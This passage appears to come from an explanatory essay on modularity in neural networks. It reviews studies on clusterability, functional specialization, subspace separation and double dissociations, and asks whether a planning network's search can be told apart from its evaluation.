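A low value means the groups are well separated. Dividing by the total degree stops the measure from favouring divisions that just split off one weakly connected neuron.

Suppose a network has four neurons, with an edge of strength 4 between a and b, another of strength 4 between c and d, and an edge of strength 1 between a and c. The degrees are 5 for a and c, and 4 for b and d. If we group a with b and c with d, only the edge of strength 1 crosses the boundary, and each group has a total degree of 9. The normalized cut is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. If we group a with c and b with d instead, both strong edges cross the boundary, and the normalized cut is 8/10 + 8/8 = 1.8.

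The normalized cut divided by the number of groups is roughly the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside the group. For the better grouping, this share is one ninth.

A network with a thousand neurons has too many possible groupings to check one by one, so Filan and colleagues use a shortcut called spectral clustering. It finds the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix $I - D^{-1}A$, where $A$ lists the edge strengths and $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and when the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.

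In the four-neuron example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number. The next is 0.2, and its eigenvector gives a, b, c and d the numbers 4, 5, −4 and −5. The algorithm uses these numbers as coordinates, so a and b end up close together and far from c and d. The standard k-means method then sorts the points into $k$ groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. This recovers the better grouping here, but it may miss the best one in a large network.

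The normalized cut can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Suppose the four neurons form a chain in which b feeds a, a feeds c and c feeds d, and each neuron passes on positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we divide both the weight into a and a's constant by 4, and multiply the weight out of a by 4, the chain still computes the same thing. But the edge strengths along the chain change from 4, 1 and 4 to 1, 4 and 4, and the lowest possible normalized cut rises from 2/9 to 1. Filan and colleagues rescale weights to a standard size when they train networks to be clusterable, so training can't lower the cut this way.

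### How clusterable are trained networks?

Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups of neurons and measured clusterability in two ways. Absolute clusterability is the normalized cut. Relative clusterability compares that cut with the cuts of 50 networks made by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer. This comparison accounts for clusters that uneven weights create by chance. For example, a network whose weights are mostly zero is easier to divide, wherever the remaining weights are.

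They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and on a similar collection of clothing images. They also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. They pruned some networks, removing the weakest connections until only 10% remained. They trained others with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, or with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind.

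| Network and task | Training | Normalized cut | Shuffled networks | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning and L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Pruning and dropout | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
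| Larger convolutional, colour photos | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, colour photos | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

In the fully connected networks, pruning lowered the cut by similar amounts for the trained networks and their shuffled copies, so most of its effect came from having fewer connections. Dropout widened the gap between the trained and shuffled networks. When Filan and colleagues shuffled only the weights that survived pruning, the trained networks still had lower cuts than the shuffled copies, so the pattern of surviving connections could not fully explain the clusters.

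Learning seems to matter too. The researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not memorize. After pruning, these networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When trained longer on only 3,000 noise images, ten networks without dropout memorized every label, and each had a lower cut than all of its shuffles.

The negative results in the table are large, however. Shuffling the weights made both the network trained with the L1 penalty and the larger convolutional network trained without dropout far easier to divide. Training can therefore produce wiring that is much less clustered than a random arrangement of the same weights.

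Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Each had a lower cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.13, while its shuffles averaged 4.19. Inception-V3 had the lowest cut of the six, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94. The parallel branches in its architecture probably explain most of its clusterability.

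Even in the more clusterable networks, most of each group's connection strength leads outside the group. The share is about 74% for the pruned digit networks and about 70% with dropout, compared with about 92% for a division into 12 equal groups that ignored the weights. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and described its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that version, five of the ten networks trained without dropout on small greyscale photos were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles.

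The number of groups matters for our question because a split between search and evaluation would have two parts. When Filan and colleagues repeated the test with two groups, none of 40 pruned networks had a lower cut than all its shuffles, whereas nearly all did with 4, 7 or 10 groups. This may be because the two-way division with the lowest cut separates early layers from late ones, and shuffling weights within each layer would barely affect that cut. Such a division would also be a poor guide to function, since a network could easily spread both search and evaluation over many layers.

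### Do the clusters have different functions?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of images squeezed side by side into one. In the "same" version, both halves show the same kind of thing, and the network names it. In the "different" version, the network adds the numbers of the two halves and gives the last digit of the sum, so it could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. All 20 networks trained on the "different" version had lower cuts than all 50 of their shuffles, compared with 13 of 20 for the "same" version. But in absolute terms, the "different" networks' cuts were not consistently lower than those of the "same" networks.

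Another experiment produced evidence against the idea. The researchers mixed the digit images with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count, and expected the mixture to produce more clustering than either task alone. Instead, the average cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) studied clusters in image classifiers by comparing each cluster's neurons within a layer with random groups of the same size from that layer. Deletion tests showed that clusters were unusually likely to be important to the network's accuracy, though they were not always more important on average. Neurons in the same cluster also tended to respond to the same features of an image, but they were not reliably tuned to the same class of object. The clusters were therefore not arbitrary,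 but neurons can share a preference for a visual feature without carrying out a separate stage of a computation.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested whether clustered wiring causes specialization by connecting two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The modules could solve this by each recognising its own digit and sending the other module a single bit, "odd" or "even".

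The researchers varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network could use. They measured the wiring with a standard score called $Q$, which compares the share of connections inside groups with the share expected by chance. For this network,

$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

so $Q$ is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when the modules are completely separate.

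They then measured specialization in three ways. They trained a probe to read each digit from one module's activations, silenced one module to see which digit the network could no longer identify, and tested how similar a module's activations stayed when they fixed one digit and changed the other. For each measure, they rescaled the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect performance is 1, then took the difference between the module's scores for the two digits. Suppose a probe of one module can read the module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are about 0.94 and 0.56, and the module's specialization is about 0.39.

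All three measures stayed low until the modules were almost disconnected. With 10% of the possible connections between modules, about 62 in each direction, $Q$ is 0.41. Researchers would usually consider that very modular, but Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization in that range. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), two of the three measures began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections remaining. The earlier paper concludes that a network can have fairly modular wiring and "almost no functional modularity whatsoever".

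The task may partly explain why the wiring had to be so sparse. The modules needed to exchange only one bit, and even a few dozen connections can carry much more than that. Search and evaluation would need to exchange far more. In Shannon's chess program, for example, the search repeatedly passes a whole position to the scoring function and gets back a number. A network that worked this way could have strong connections between two parts with different jobs. Separate functions can also share the same neurons, as in the layer that stores material and king safety as $m+s$ and $m-s$. So neither a high nor a low normalized cut would settle whether a network's search is separate from its evaluation.

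Béna and Goodman also found that specialization depended on the task and on the network's resources. Modules specialized less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then helped predict the other. When both modules could see both digits, they specialized mainly when each was too small to recognize both. Specialization also changed from one time step to the next. If only one digit had appeared, both modules began to represent it. When the second appeared, each module shifted to representing its own digit, and then the specialization faded. A single measurement could miss this kind of change in a recurrent network that plans over several steps.

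### Grouping neurons by their inputs or by their effects

Function itself can mean at least two things here. Two neurons might be alike because they respond to the same inputs, or because they have the same effect on the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these upstream and downstream similarity. One of their upstream measures is how strongly the activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two neurons vary together across images. One of their downstream measures compares how the network's outputs $y_o$ respond to small changes in each neuron:

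$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij}=|\mathrm{cov}(h_i,h_j)|,\qquad S^{\text{down}}_{ij}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\sum_o \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\Big|.$$

They applied eight such measures, four of each kind, to 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits, and grouped the neurons in each layer to maximize $Q$. The upstream measures produced mostly similar groupings, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. The mismatch was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

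This could matter a lot in a chess network. Two neurons might both respond to a weak king, but one changes the choice of move while the other changes the estimate of who is winning. An upstream measure would group them together, while a downstream measure would separate them. Someone looking for an evaluator might reasonably want either grouping, so they would have to say which they meant before checking whether the network was modular.

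Lange and colleagues also found that dropout increased modularity more than any other method they tried, although they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed, but neurons within a group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. They suggest this may also explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' networks. If so, some of the strongest evidence for clusters in the weights comes from duplicated neurons rather than from groups that do different jobs.

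### Training pressures that produce clusters

Engineers can also push a network towards clustered wiring. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the small eigenvalues used in spectral clustering, since a network with lower eigenvalues is easier to divide. In small pruned networks, this lowered the average cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

They had more success by changing the weights before training. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. After training and pruning on digits, the average cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost no change in accuracy. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks. The tags were random, so the result also shows that a network can have strongly clustered wiring simply because it started that way.

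More recent work has looked for training conditions that make the wiring follow the structure of the task. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks on four unrelated problems at once, each with its own input and output, and added random noise to every neuron during training. When all neurons received the same amount of noise, the networks mixed the four problems together. When more active neurons received more noise, the wiring separated into four channels, one for each problem.

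For a network with one hidden layer, they calculated how much error the noise adds on average. If $w_{oi}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $i$ to output $o$, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and its variance grows as $|h_i|^\alpha$, the extra error is

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{o,i} w_{oi}^2\,|h_i|^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0$, every neuron gets the same noise, which acts as an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Rotating the hidden layer does not change that penalty, so it does not favor separate neurons for material and safety over neurons for suitably scaled versions of $m+s$ and $m-s$. With $\alpha$ above 0, the penalty also depends on which neurons are active, and mixing can increase it. But the effect required nonlinear neurons, and a linear network stayed mixed even with activity-dependent noise. Stronger noise produced clearer modules but also larger errors. The amount of training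 data needed grew exponentially with the number of separate problems.

Another option is to make groups of neurons compete. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into four groups and kept only the most active group switched on for each image. Training rewarded the network for choosing a group decisively and for using all four groups about equally often. To measure specialization, they calculated the mutual information between an image's class and its most active group, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and at most 1.39 with four groups. It was 0.036 after ordinary training, 0.049 after training that encouraged clustered weights, and 0.649 with competition. Accuracy was about 58% or 59% in all three cases.

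By that measure, clustered weights seem to do almost nothing for specialization, but another test by Rossigneux and Haroun gave more mixed results. They assigned each class to the group it activated most, deleted one group at a time and compared how much accuracy fell on that group's own classes and on the others. In one layer, the difference was 22 percentage points with clustered weights and 11 with competition. In the next layer, it was 14 and 18. A few groups in the clustered network had most of the classes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Still, deleting a group hurt accuracy on its own classes more than on the others in both networks. The mutual information test also favours a method that trains the network to pick groups decisively.

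### What about networks that plan?

No published study seems to have applied these clustering measures to a network known to plan. The nearest case is *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), by Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, which studies agents that choose how to move around tiny grids, either avoiding obstacles on the way to a goal or finding the correct one of two keys. Soligo and colleagues gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections more than short ones, much as long nerve fibres take more resources in a brain. They also periodically swapped neurons' positions during training to shorten the strongest connections.

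The agents' networks divided into modules for different directions of movement. In one network, disabling a single module reduced up and down moves by 95%. At the point where modules appeared, the wiring penalty lowered performance by an average of 11% to 13% in the obstacle tasks and by less than 1% in the key task.

This division makes sense under a penalty on wiring. An agent on a grid can often work out its horizontal and vertical moves with little communication between the two, so separating them saves a lot of wiring. Separating search from evaluation might save much less, because the two would have to keep exchanging positions and scores. The experiment could not have settled whether search and evaluation would separate, because nobody has shown that these agents plan, and Soligo and colleagues applied the wiring penalty only to the network that chose actions. A second network, separate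 from the start, estimated the value of each state during training.

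## Can functions be separate when no neuron is specialized?

Two functions can share every neuron in a layer and still be independent of each other. The normalized cut would miss this because it only divides neurons into groups. To find such a separation, researchers look for directions in activation space, remove some, and see which abilities the network loses. They have found clear separations this way in networks whose individual neurons respond to a mixture of things. But the functions they separated mostly run in parallel, while search depends on evaluation.

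### Two quantities in two neurons

Suppose a layer stores material $m$ and king safety $s$ in two neurons with activations

$$h_1 = 0.8m - 0.6s, \qquad h_2 = 0.6m + 0.8s.$$

This rotates the pair $(m, s)$ by about 37 degrees. A position with 1 point of material and 6 of safety gives activations of −2.8 and 5.4. The next layer can recover both quantities, since $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2 = 1$ and $-0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2 = 6$.

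If an experimenter silences the first neuron, the next layer reads 3.24 for material and 4.32 for safety. If they silence the second, it reads −2.24 and 1.68. All four readings are wrong. The experimenter can instead remove only the activity along the safety direction, (−0.6, 0.8). This leaves activations of 0.8 and 0.6, from which the next layer still reads 1 for material but reads 0 for safety. Removing the activity along the material direction, (0.8, 0.6), reduces the material reading to 0 and leaves the safety reading unchanged.

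Sometimes a rotation can't separate two quantities, but a map that also skews the space can. If the first neuron carries $m+s$ and the second carries $s$ alone, where $m$ is material and $s$ is safety, then material lies along (1, 0) and safety along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, and a rotation preserves that angle, so it can't make them perpendicular.

### Three levels of separation

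Saha and colleagues turned this idea into a series of tests. For a layer of $D$ neurons with activations $\mathbf{h}(x)$ on input $x$, they look for a matrix $Q$ that divides the activations into three blocks:

$$Q\,\mathbf{h}(x) = [\,\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}\,], \qquad d_A + d_B + d_{\text{res}} = D.$$

Block A should serve one function and block B the other. The residual block holds everything else, because a layer usually represents more than the two functions under study. The tests differ in which matrices they allow:

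| Level | What $Q$ may do | A layer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level modularity | Reorder the neurons | $m$ and $s$ |
| Orthogonal modularity | Rotate the activations | $0.8m-0.6s$ and $0.6m+0.8s$ |
| Linear modularity | Also stretch and skew them, up to a limit | $m+s$ and $s$ |

A layer that passes one test also passes the tests below it in the table.

The limit in the last row is on the condition number, which is the most a map stretches any direction divided by the least. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and the map that separates $m+s$ from $s$ has one of about 2.6. If the first neuron carried $m+100s$ instead, the two directions would be about half a degree apart, and the map would need a condition number of about 10,000. Without a limit, a map could stretch very small differences into an apparent split.

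For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train $Q$ so that a simple readout can perform task A from block A alone and task B from block B alone. Then they test the split by damaging the network. At every time step they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the network continue. They measure how clearly the two tasks come apart with the double dissociation index:

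$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(t_A, t_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big).$$

Removing block A lowers accuracy by $t_A$ on task A, the intended target, and by $c_A$ on task B. Removing block B lowers it by $t_B$ on task B and by $c_B$ on task A. The index uses the smaller intended effect and the larger side effect, so a selective result from removing one block can't make up for an unselective result from removing the other.

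In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. Intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. Subtracting the larger side effect (0.036) from the smaller intended effect (0.314) gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so the index could hardly have exceeded 0.37.

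### Separation in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues also trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 11 simple tasks from neuroscience at once. They tried to separate two tasks that have little in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report the stronger of two stimuli.

Some of the networks used the softplus curve, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied at least three times as much on one of the two tasks as on the other. In the tanh networks, only 30% did. Earlier researchers had concluded that such networks lacked modular structure. The table gives the index for each way of choosing what to remove.

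| Network and tasks | Most specialized neurons | Best reordering found | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, same two tasks | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | Near 0 | Not given | Near 0 | 0.28 |

In these tasks, a random response would be close enough to the target about one time in five, so 0.73 is near the highest value we could expect. The tanh networks would look completely unmodular if we removed only neurons, yet much of what they need for each task lies along directions specific to that task. In the softplus networks, the linear map scores slightly lower than the rotation, even though every rotation is also a linear map. This can happen because the maps are trained to make each block sufficient for its task, which does not exactly maximize the index.

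The motion and colour networks also show that a probe can find a direction that the network barely depends on. The researchers found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its quantity, and the two were almost perpendicular. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The clear double dissociation appeared only when they removed blocks of about 15 dimensions. Similarly, a direction that predicts a chess network's evaluation may have little effect on its moves.

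The separation in these networks was far from complete. Removing the residual block lowered accuracy on both motion and colour to about 72%, so both judgements also relied on it. The index does not measure this shared reliance because it covers only the two named blocks.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

In larger networks, Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style. They trained their maps on 640,000 images, made by redrawing each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings. For each image in a new set, they counted how many of its 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style, and compared this with the count for the content subspace. A ratio of 1 means the style subspace is no better than the content subspace at matching style. They calculated a similar ratio for content.

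For Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, the best reordering of neurons gave ratios of 1.1 for style and 1.0 for content. A rotation raised them to 7.2 and 2.6, and a linear map to 16.1 and 5.3. The method mostly failed on ResNets, an older family of image networks. In the five ResNets tested, neither ratio rose above 1.3 even with a linear map.

In language models, the researchers tried to separate grammar from meaning by matching sentences with the same structure but different words, or the same meaning but different structure. They measured how much more accurate the intended subspace was than the other subspace at finding the right sentence, as a fraction of the intended subspace's accuracy. In GPT-2 XL, this advantage was 0 for both grammar and meaning when the map could only reorder neurons. It was 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning with a rotation, and 0.95 and 0.79 with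 a linear map.

These tests measured where information is in the vision and language models, but the researchers did not remove any subspaces. Given what happened with the single motion direction, removing the style subspace might change more than how a network handles style.

A flexible map might also create a split that the network doesn't have, so Saha and colleagues ran several checks. For each map they learned in the motion and colour networks, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. It was 0.010 when they shuffled the correct answers and learned the maps again. Shuffling the content and style labels brought the image ratios back to about 1.

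Another check used pictures of handwritten digits in 100 styles. The method could separate a picture's content from its style, but could not separate its content from the digit it showed. This is reassuring because anything that fully represents a particular picture of a 7 also represents that it is a 7. Some of the maps for Swin-Base had condition numbers of around 10,000, but the separation appeared across a wide range of values.

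### Masks that isolate a function's weights

An earlier method was used to look for separate weights instead of separate directions. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) pointed out that neurons can merely pass signals along, so two functions can share neurons without sharing the weights that do the computing. They froze a trained network and gave each weight a learnable probability of being switched on. Then they trained these probabilities on one task, with a penalty for keeping weights. The resulting mask shows which weights the task needs. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and shows what the network can do without them.

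They first tried this on networks that could either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. When only the weights for addition were left, an ordinary feed-forward network tended to add even when the input told it to multiply. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

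Another experiment required networks to perform the same operation twice, adding $a$ to $b$ and $c$ to $d$. When the researchers deleted the weights that an LSTM needed for the first sum, its accuracy fell to 2% on that sum and stayed at 100% on the other. Deleting the weights for the second sum had the reverse effect. The double dissociation was almost perfect, so the LSTM had learned addition twice, even though reusing one adder would have been efficient.

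A network that searches has to score many positions, and it might learn several evaluators instead of one. Replacing one of them would then change only some of the scores. Csordás and colleagues suggest that standard networks find it hard to route different data to the same weights, because those weights also have to transform the data. In their experiments, weight sharing depended more on whether two operations had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation.

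### Sparse training and specialized weights

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) measured how specialized individual weights are. Their networks had three hidden layers and calculated five results from two binary numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded how much each result changed. For each result, they then selected the quarter of weights in each layer that affected it most.

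If $a_q$ is the total importance of weight $q$ and $p_{r,q}$ is the share of it that belongs to result $r$, then with $R$ results the modularity score is

$$M = \frac{\sum_q a_q z_q}{\sum_q a_q}, \qquad z_q = \frac{\sum_r p_{r,q}^2 - 1/R}{1 - 1/R}.$$

$z_q$ is 1 for a weight that matters for only one result and 0 for a weight that matters equally for all of them. $M$ is the average $z_q$, counting important weights more heavily. If we applied $z_q$ to search and evaluation, a weight with 90% of its importance for one and 10% for the other would score 0.64.

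After ordinary training, the median specialization scores were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three layers. An L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, raised the score mainly in the later layers. With a fairly strong penalty, the score in the last hidden layer rose from 0.52 to 0.88 between 1,000 and 5,000 rounds of training, while the first layer stayed much less specialized. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced less specialization in the later layers.

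Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers calculate features used for many results, and that later layers make the results easier to separate. The later layers are also closest to the five separate outputs, so some specialization there is unsurprising. Testing one weight at a time can make a weight look unimportant if another weight does the same job. $M$ also doesn't measure whether a group of weights works by itself. The researchers tested that separately by keeping only the weights selected for one result. With the L1 penalty, these weights preserved most of the network's accuracy on that result and did worse on the others.

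### Subspaces that barely overlap

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) found that transformers can separate information without a penalty for sparsity. The researchers generated sequences from five hidden random processes, combining the five outputs at each step into a single symbol. The network had to predict the next symbol, and nothing in its training data showed that there were five processes. Tracking every combination of their states would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but tracking each process separately would take only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions also tended to use the compact form.

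To find the subspace for each process, the researchers varied that process while holding the other four fixed. They measured the overlap between two subspaces as

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{d_{\min}}\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\min}} \cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two. Overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. For the layer with activations $m+s$ and $s$, where the directions are 45 degrees apart, it is 0.5. During training, overlap fell sharply between all ten pairs of processes, at least for the two main directions of each.

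A second measure counts dimensions. By a standard result in linear algebra,

$$\dim(A+B) = \dim A + \dim B - \dim(A\cap B).$$

If the subspaces share no direction, their dimensions add up to the dimension of the whole. In the trained network they added up to 14, while the whole had only 12 dimensions. Equal totals don't establish that subspaces are perpendicular, although Shai and colleagues treat them as a sign of it. In the layer with activations $m+100s$ and $s$, the totals are equal, yet the overlap is 0.9999. Counting dimensions is therefore a much weaker test than measuring angles. Neither test involves damaging the network, so both show where it keeps its information but not what it uses that information for.

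### A double dissociation without modules

Even when damaging a network produces a strong double dissociation, the network may not have a separate part for each function. The standard counterexample is Plaut's reading network, which lost the ability to read either concrete or abstract words, depending on the damage.

*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this happened. Both kinds of word used both the recurrent and the feed-forward connections, but the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent ones hurt concrete words more.

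A game-playing network could behave the same way. Planning might rely more on recurrent connections, which allow more steps of computation, while scoring might rely more on the connections that bring in details of the current position. Damaging one set at a time could then produce a double dissociation even if both abilities used both sets.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. The network in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* has a single mechanism, but its performance after damage varies along a bell curve, and the opposite ends of the curve look like losses of different abilities. Plaut found that lesions of equal size had varied effects, which makes single cases risky to interpret. Averaging over many lesions or networks, as Saha and colleagues did with their ten motion and colour networks, reduces this risk.

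Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to infer structure, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. Such evidence is much easier to get from artificial networks than from patients, because an experimenter can repeat a lesion exactly, compare it with random damage of the same size, and then restore the network.

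### When one function uses the other

Search and evaluation pose a different problem, because a search that gets bad scores will choose bad moves. Imagine testing Shannon's chess program, where the two are separate pieces of code, on how well it scores single positions and how often it finds the best move by looking ahead. The results might look like this, if guessing is right 30% of the time on both tests:

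| Damage | Scoring | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Search removed | 90% | 30% |
| Evaluation removed | 30% | 30% |

Each lesion reduces accuracy on its intended test by 0.6. But removing the evaluation also reduces planning accuracy by 0.6. The double dissociation index is therefore 0, the lowest possible score, even though the program's parts are completely replaceable.

Two pairs of tasks in Saha and colleagues' results have a similar relationship. In the first pair, both tasks require comparing two stimuli, but one presents them together and the other puts a delay between them, so the delayed task needs the same comparison plus memory. In the second pair, both tasks require comparing stimuli, but one also requires ignoring irrelevant ones. The highest index for either pair was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

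Saha and colleagues are right, by their definition, to count these as failures to find modularity. But a one-way dissociation, in which damage to memory impairs only the delayed task, could produce an index of 0. Their training method also makes such a dissociation hard to find, because it requires each block to be sufficient for its own task. The block for the delayed task must therefore include the comparison. Similarly, a block sufficient for planning would have to include evaluation.

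The measures of overlap from Csordás and colleagues suit this situation better. Suppose evaluation needs 200 weights and planning needs 1,000, including all of those 200. The shared weights are only 20% of the weights that either task uses, but they are 100% of the smaller set. This combination suggests that evaluation is part of planning.

If a network has separate parts, damage to search should therefore spare scoring, while damage to evaluation should harm both. But the same pattern can appear without separate parts. Bullinaria argues that fully distributed networks can produce one-way dissociations, because some tasks survive damage better than others. Planning is likely to be more fragile than scoring. If a plan needs five correct steps in a row, and each step uses the same machinery as a single score, then a network that gets 99% of single scores right will get about 95% of plans right.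 Damage that lowers scoring to 80% will lower planning to about 33%.

An experimenter could distinguish these cases by varying the amount of damage. If planning and scoring share machinery, they should decline together along a predictable curve. If a lesion lowered planning to 33% while scoring stayed at 99%, shared machinery would be a much less plausible explanation, especially if random lesions of the same size had no such effect.

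An experimenter can find a dissociation in the other direction by measuring something other than the quality of the final move. In Shannon's program, a new scoring function changes the scores but not which positions a full search visits, and a deeper search visits more positions without changing any position's score. Sternberg asks for this kind of evidence. The separation would be less clean in a program with alpha-beta pruning, where scores affect which positions the search visits. In a trained network, the experimenter would first have to find out which lines of play the network considers.

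Researchers could also damage the evaluation and supply correct scores from elsewhere. If planning recovers, the search must still have been working. Shi and colleagues did something similar with arithmetic. They took the weights for addition out of a trained network and used them to calculate $a+b$, then passed the answer to the weights for multiplication to get $a(a+b)$. With stronger sparsity penalties, the combination matched or beat the original network's accuracy on $a(a+b)$ without further training.

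However, the researchers converted the intermediate answer to ones and zeros and fed it back in the network's usual input format. They did not show that the original network passed its own sums between its parts this way. A planning network might pass scores in an unknown format, as in the trained tree search that Guez and colleagues built.

The transformers that Shai and colleagues studied suggest that one process can depend on another and still have its own subspace. In one version of their experiment, the five processes formed a chain, with the output of each affecting the behaviour of the next. The network still needed only about 10 dimensions, because each symbol reveals the outputs of all five processes and so lets the network update its estimate of each one separately. When the researchers replaced some symbols with random ones, the input no longer revealed those outputs reliably,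 and tracking the processes separately lost useful information. Networks still learned the compact representation first, but with a lot of noise they later used more dimensions. Search and evaluation inside a network exchange scores that never appear in its input, so this result may not carry over to them.

Evaluation may also depend on search. A network's score for a position might already include some lookahead, especially if the network was trained on the results of deep searches. Damaging either search or evaluation would then impair the other. An experimenter who measured only scoring and planning would find no dissociation in either direction, even if the network had two distinct parts.

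## What do policy and value heads on a shared trunk show?

AlphaGo Zero's designers gave its network two outputs, a policy head for moves and a value head for the expected result. Experiments with similar networks show that choosing actions and predicting results often require different information. But the two heads don't separate planning from evaluation, because both heads evaluate, and a network can have both without planning at all.

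### One trunk and two kinds of error

Silver and colleagues train AlphaGo Zero's network to match the tree search's move probabilities and to predict who won. If the network outputs move probabilities $p_a$ and a value $v$, the loss for a position is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is the final result, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for move $a$. The squared difference is the value error. The sum over moves is the move-prediction error, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term penalizes the squares of all the weights $\theta$, with $c = 10^{-4}$.

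If the player to move won but the network's value was 0.2, the value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the search gave move A 80% and move B 20%, while the network gave each 50%, the move-prediction error is 0.69. It would fall to 0.50 if the network matched the search's percentages exactly. The loss gives the two errors equal weight.

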